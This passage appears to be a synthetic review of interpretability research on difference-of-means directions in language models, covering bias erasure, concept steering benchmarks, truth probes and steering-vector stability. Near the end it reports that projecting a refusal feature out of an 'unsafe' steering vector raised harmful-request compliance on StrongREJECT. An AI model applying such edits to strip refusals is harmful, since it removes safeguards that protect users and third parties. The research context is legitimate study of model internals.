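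Karvonen and Marks computed a difference of means δ for race and another for gender, using a separate set of synthetic decision prompts. They divided each coordinate of δ by its standard deviation, scaled the result to length one, and set every activation's component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They applied this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and token. In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the edit reduced the differences between groups to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

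Dividing each coordinate of δ by its within-group standard deviation turns δ towards the probe direction. In the running example, δ = (3, 1) and the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, so the result is (1, 2). Erasing this direction leaves 71% of the gap between the group means, and by the equal-means theorem, a new classifier could still use what remains. An edit can therefore make decisions much fairer without hiding gender completely.

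Centring also mattered for the Gemma-3 models. In early trials, setting the components to zero instead left them unable to give valid answers, though it worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral Small. With the centred edit, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 in the two Gemma-3 models.

The edit may also remove bias more easily on the résumé test than on the benchmarks Fabien used, because the test measures what happens when only the candidate's apparent gender or race changes, and the edit removes exactly that signal. Karvonen and Marks don't claim to remove general associations, such as the one between nursing and caregiving. Such associations can differ from the bias in the résumé test, where the models favoured women for jobs in a field that stereotypes associate with men.

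### Why erasing gender may not reduce bias

One plausible explanation for Fabien's result is that the model encodes gender redundantly. Later layers may rebuild what a single-layer edit removes, as they did in the speech models. The all-layer edit to hiring decisions fits this explanation, but Karvonen and Marks don't compare it with the same edit at a single layer. Cyberey and colleagues, however, removed most of the bias score in several models by editing only one layer. None of these experiments tests whether redundancy explains a failure on a bias benchmark.

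Models may also attach stereotypes directly to occupation words rather than through gender. A model could learn that nurses are caring and surgeons are decisive without using the gender direction. The first-name study partly tested this and found that occupations shift the gender read-out, but that the read-out misses much of the bias.

Two studies targeted the stereotype itself. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) ablated features that connect gender with profession and reported less bias without a loss of general competence. Its tests included 720 sentences in which the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to, and in 240 of them the pronoun contradicted the occupation's majority gender. In *GKnow* (2026), by contrast, ablating the neurons linked only to stereotyped gender was not enough to change the model's final predictions. This may be because stereotypes rely largely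 on the same neurons as factual gender, in which case an edit can't remove one without damaging the other. Both studies ablated features or neurons, so neither shows what removing δ would do.

Another possibility is that later layers use gender nonlinearly. When Fabien plotted the activations of his gender sentences, gender was not encoded linearly along his direction. In two dimensions, he saw two clusters, and a straight line could separate the genders within each one. Suppose that women and men differ by (1, 1) in one cluster and by (1, −1) in the other. If the clusters are equally large, δ is (1, 0). Erasing δ makes the overall means equal, but women and men still differ by 1 along the second coordinate within each cluster, in opposite directions. A later layer that can tell the clusters apart could still use gender. Fabien's plots make this plausible for GPT-J, but he didn't test whether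 it accounts for the benchmark scores.

The benchmarks may measure something other than the model's use of gender. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses several, and erasing gender would affect their scores differently. WinoBias compares how accurately a model resolves pronouns when they match an occupation's stereotype and when they don't. Erasing gender should narrow the gap in accuracy. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model follows a stereotype even when the text gives the answer. If the answer depends on which person is the woman, erasing gender could make the model less accurate.

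StereoSet offers a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one for sentences such as "Girls tend to be more [BLANK] than boys", an example given in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026). A model that can't distinguish girls from boys has little basis for choosing between the first two options, but it may also become worse at rejecting the third. The same paper reported this kind of trade-off with an existing debiasing method, which brought Llama-3.2's gender score closer to balance but substantially lowered its score for coherent language.

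Bias scores can be sensitive to the prompt. In *GKnow*, an OLMo model changed its most likely answer about the usual gender of doctors when the question listed "women or men" instead of "men or women". In the hiring study, adding details about the company raised Mistral Small's racial bias from 2% to 11%. An edit to a model with a real but modest effect could easily look inconsistent across such tests. A good score can also mislead. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) argues that debiasing reduces the obvious bias that simple benchmarks detect but leaves more complex associations in place. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) therefore builds its steering vectors from BBQ and also tests them on StereoSet and on a benchmark that uses adversarial prompts.

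Many tests force the model to choose a gender, so removing the evidence for one answer can leave the model with a default. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) edited gender directions in models that describe images of people at work. Erasing a direction computed from text changed the output of one model, and adding a direction computed from images could raise the share of people described as female to 100%. The paper does not claim to have reduced bias, because such steering "replaces one default with another".

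## Comparisons on other concepts

Gender is a single concept, and texts that differ in gender are fairly easy to collect. Testing whether the difference of means does as well on other concepts requires comparing it with other methods on many concepts, using the same data and scoring. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but prompting and finetuning steered the models far better.

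### Detection and steering on AxBench

The 500 concepts came from lists made for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the features without labels, and a language model then describes what each one seems to represent.

For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that mentioned it. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's responses to unrelated instructions. The test texts also included harder negatives, which used an ambiguous word in a different sense from the concept.

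Wu and colleagues computed δ from the activations of all tokens at two layers of each model. For detection, they combined the tokens' read-outs along δ into one score per text. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is chance).

For steering, they added a multiple of δ while the model answered everyday instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

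score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but one that never mentions the concept scores 0 however good it is otherwise. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | What it does | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
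|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B only) | Retrains all the weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small update to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
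| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen by detection | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | Trains a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | – |

The small differences in detection between δ, the probe and ReFT-r1 are not statistically significant. In steering, δ did more than twice as well as the probe, which fits the gender results, but less than half as well as ReFT-r1.

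### Why detection was easier than steering

Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, so a method could do well at detection without capturing much about meaning. The positive and negative texts also differed in more than the concept. Different models wrote them. The instructions for the positive texts matched the concept's genre (ordinary text, code or mathematics), while 70% of the instructions for the negative texts called for ordinary text. For a programming concept, δ therefore probably includes a component for code in general.

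That component does little harm in detection, where most test texts differ in the same way. In steering, it pushes the model towards code, while a judge checks whether the model is answering an everyday question. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) finds that AxBench steering scores differ considerably between genres, and suggests that this way of choosing instructions puts trained methods at a disadvantage.

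Steering also depends on how far the edit moves the activation. Wu and colleagues found that larger steering strengths always made the models worse at following instructions. Suppose only movement along some direction v makes the model mention the concept, and δ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with v. Adding enough δ to move the activation one unit along v also moves it 3.2 units perpendicular to v. The worst-case theorem about δ doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only the sign of the effect on a linear predictor.

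ReFT-r1 avoids some of this waste because its training rewards a direction for making the desired response more likely. That objective isn't enough by itself, since a steering vector trained only on it scored just 0.026. Better detection doesn't guarantee better steering either, since choosing SAE features by detection raised the AUROC by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score.

### Later results on the same benchmark

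Two replies argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by an output score, which estimates how well a feature can steer, and nearly tripled the SAE steering score in Gemma-2-9B. AxBench's original scores for that model were 0.17 for SAEs and 0.24 for the difference of means, so the selected features would score about twice as high as the difference of means.

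Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. Their features steered almost as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. They tested only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum, which is easier than steering towards 500 concepts fixed in advance. Even so, the two replies make it doubtful that δ steers better than a well-chosen SAE feature. They don't cast doubt on prompting's lead, although Jørgensen and Hansen point out that training these models to follow instructions favours prompting.

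Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from a difference of means and try to remove whatever doesn't belong to the concept. Their method, CCS, needs texts for several concepts:

1. Average the mean activations of all the concepts to get a grand mean, and subtract it from the target concept's mean. Call the result δₜ.
2. For each concept c, compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far its activations spread from the grand mean in every direction.
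3. Form A = Sₜ − r·(average S_c of the other concepts), where r sets the weight of the other concepts.
4. Take the k leading eigenvectors of A, project δₜ onto the space they span, and steer with the result.

The projection keeps directions along which the target concept's activations vary widely and the other concepts' activations don't. The table compares it with δ in Gemma-2-9B. All scores except those for AxBench run from 0 to 100.

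| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference of means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

In this model, the difference of means did better than prompting on everything except the AxBench concepts. An instruction can name a topic like the Golden Gate Bridge exactly, which may be why prompting has such a large lead on those concepts. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where prompting matched or beat the difference of means on personality and emotions.

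CCS beat δ in all three models. On AxBench it scored 75% to 151% higher, and 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the judge model did. Xenos and colleagues tuned every method separately for each concept, but CCS still scored 0.70 on AxBench in Gemma with fixed values of k and r.

They also measured how much a confound can lower steering scores. For ten AxBench concepts, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Steering with the unprojected δₜ scored 0.306, down from 0.565 with a natural mix of topics. This δₜ had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data without using topic labels. Projecting the known topic direction out of δₜ scored 0.583, so a researcher who can label a confound may not need CCS, which is more complicated.

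Other comparisons give smaller gaps. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring for answers at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks. At one level, its optimized method scored 0.950 and a difference of means over matched pairs scored 0.752. AxBench's scoring could give a high score to a direction that produces the same few examples every time, so *MAxBench* (2026) adds a score for how broadly the outputs cover a concept.

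### True and false statements

Two years before AxBench, Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of means with other methods on the truth of simple statements. They used two forms of it, both called mass-mean probes. For statements unlike the training data, they read out along δ itself. For new statements from the same dataset, they used Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which corrects for the within-group covariance to account for other features that overlap with truth.

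In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one kind of statement and tested it on others, including Spanish vocabulary, claims about companies, and sentences joined by "and" or "or". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the plain difference of means generalised about as well as logistic regression. Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary with either method.

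The methods differed much more in steering. The table shows how strongly each method made the models accept false statements about Spanish vocabulary, again from 0 (no change) to 1 (full effect).

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, δ | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
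| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

δ had a larger effect in every row, but its advantage was much smaller in the 70B model when the training data were true and false statements. In the opposite test, making that model reject true statements, logistic regression did better with the city data, at 0.99 compared with 0.89.

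Part of δ's advantage may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raised that probe's own score by the gap between the group means. For a probe direction w, this gives a vector of length

‖δ‖ cos(w, δ)

which is always shorter than δ unless the two directions coincide. At a cosine similarity of 0.4, the logistic regression vector would be only 40% as long. A comparison at equal lengths would show how much of the difference comes from direction.

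The probes in the last row were trained on text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, rather than on factual statements. They did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets, yet the resulting δ steered well. In the Spanish data, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a direction for probable text could succeed there. The experiment is therefore better evidence that δ has a strong effect than that the effect is specific to truth.

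Larger models seem to represent truth in a more general way, which makes a δ from one dataset more likely to work on another. In the 13B model, the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along a common one. However, steering did not always get stronger with size in the Pythia models.

### Probes that have to work on shifted data

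Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, set up a harder test of generalisation. They finetuned 24 models to judge additions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, and as if the first digit of each sum should be one higher when it mentioned Bob.

They trained each probe only on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number had at most two digits. They then tested whether the probe could recognise correct answers to Bob's hard sums, in which the shorter number had at least four digits. Finetuning had taught the model to give Bob's wrong answers to these sums.

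| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.73 |

For comparison, the models' own outputs reached 0.89 on Alice's hard sums. The covariance correction in Fisher's discriminant reduced the AUROC by 0.08, probably because it relies on a covariance measured on Alice's easy sums, which may not hold for Bob's hard ones. Marks and Tegmark left the correction out for the same reason when they tested on different datasets.

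The comparison covers only addition, and the logistic regression used a small fixed penalty on its weights. A larger penalty moves a probe's direction closer to δ, so it might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that δ can detect a concept better than a probe when the test data differ from the training data, even though probes match it on AxBench.

### How quickly the direction settles

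Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Both texts in a matched pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer that fits the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't, so they differed only in their last token. Braun computed δ at layer 13 from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared it with the δ from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over 25 draws, was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

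These figures are slightly optimistic, because the 500 pairs include the subset and have sampling error of their own. If the differences within pairs scatter independently around a true mean, a similarity of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.93 with the true direction. By the same calculation, a typical single pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with that direction, so an average can be stable even when the individual pairs point in very different directions.

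### Which measurements predict failure

A stable δ did not always steer reliably. Braun added δ to the model's activations on 500 new questions per behaviour and checked whether the answer that fits the behaviour became more likely relative to the other answer. It became less likely on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first is the average cosine similarity between δ and the difference within each pair. The second is how well δ separates the two groups:

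d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean read-outs along δ and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. Higher values of both went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

These checks are still needed when a probe has high accuracy. For one behaviour that steered poorly, the groups overlapped along δ, but Fisher's discriminant separated them completely. Across the 36 behaviours, d′ along δ did not correlate significantly with d′ along Fisher's direction.

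The first measurement can also be misleading when prompts differ. When Braun put an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour before each question and left out the answer, δ stabilised with far fewer pairs. For most behaviours, ten pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, but these vectors steered no better on average. The pairs may have agreed so closely because they shared an instruction, so it makes sense to compare agreement only between vectors built from the same kind of prompt. Braun's results come from a single layer of one model.

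### Several features in one direction

Pairs can also disagree because the two groups differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their two contrasts were medical research questions versus general instructions, and unsafe versus safe responses.

They paired each token's activation in the positive group with the most similar activation in the negative group, subtracted, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. The SAE split the medical contrast into features such as cell signalling, disease, treatment and research findings.

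To test how consistent each vector's effect was, they steered the models on 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering introduced each time, and averaged the cosine similarities between embeddings of those names. For the medical contrast, δ scored between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on the model and layer, while the separate features averaged between 0.33 and 0.46.

This difference doesn't necessarily count against δ, because medical research is a broad subject and a vector that represents it well should introduce a variety of concepts. The researchers also kept only features with recognisable effects. When they filtered randomly chosen differences in the same way, they found that the filtering explained part of the improvement. Singular value decomposition, a much simpler technique, gave comparable scores but found different features.

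A second experiment gives stronger evidence that δ can mix features with opposing effects. Adding the "unsafe" δ should make a model comply with more harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores such compliance from 0 to 1, adding δ raised the score in only one of four settings, from 0.018 to 0.057 in the middle of Qwen.

Some of the separate features represented refusing a request. When Hiramatsu and colleagues projected one of them out of δ, the score in that setting rose to 0.352. In the middle of Llama, the score rose from 0.014 to 0.084, but it changed little at later layers of both models. The unsafe examples probably evoke both harmful content and the model's tendency to refuse it, so the average includes both.

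### Conditions under which the baseline failed

In these studies, the difference of means did poorly under the following conditions:

- The goal was to steer towards a specific topic that a prompt could simply name.
- The researcher added δ late in the model. On AxBench, its steering score fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31 of the 9B model.
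- The concept was rare. When only about 1% of AxBench's test texts contained it, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from between 0.90 and 0.93 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The other methods also got worse.
- One group had an unusual mix of topics, so δ mostly represented the topic.
- The model was small. In LLaMA-2-7B, δ transferred to new kinds of statement less well than logistic regression did.
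- The training data combined opposite statements whose truth the model represented along different directions. This may be why adding the "smaller than" statements weakened steering in the 13B model.
- The differences within pairs pointed in many directions, or the two groups overlapped along δ.
- The contrast included features with opposite effects on the output, such as harmful content and refusal.
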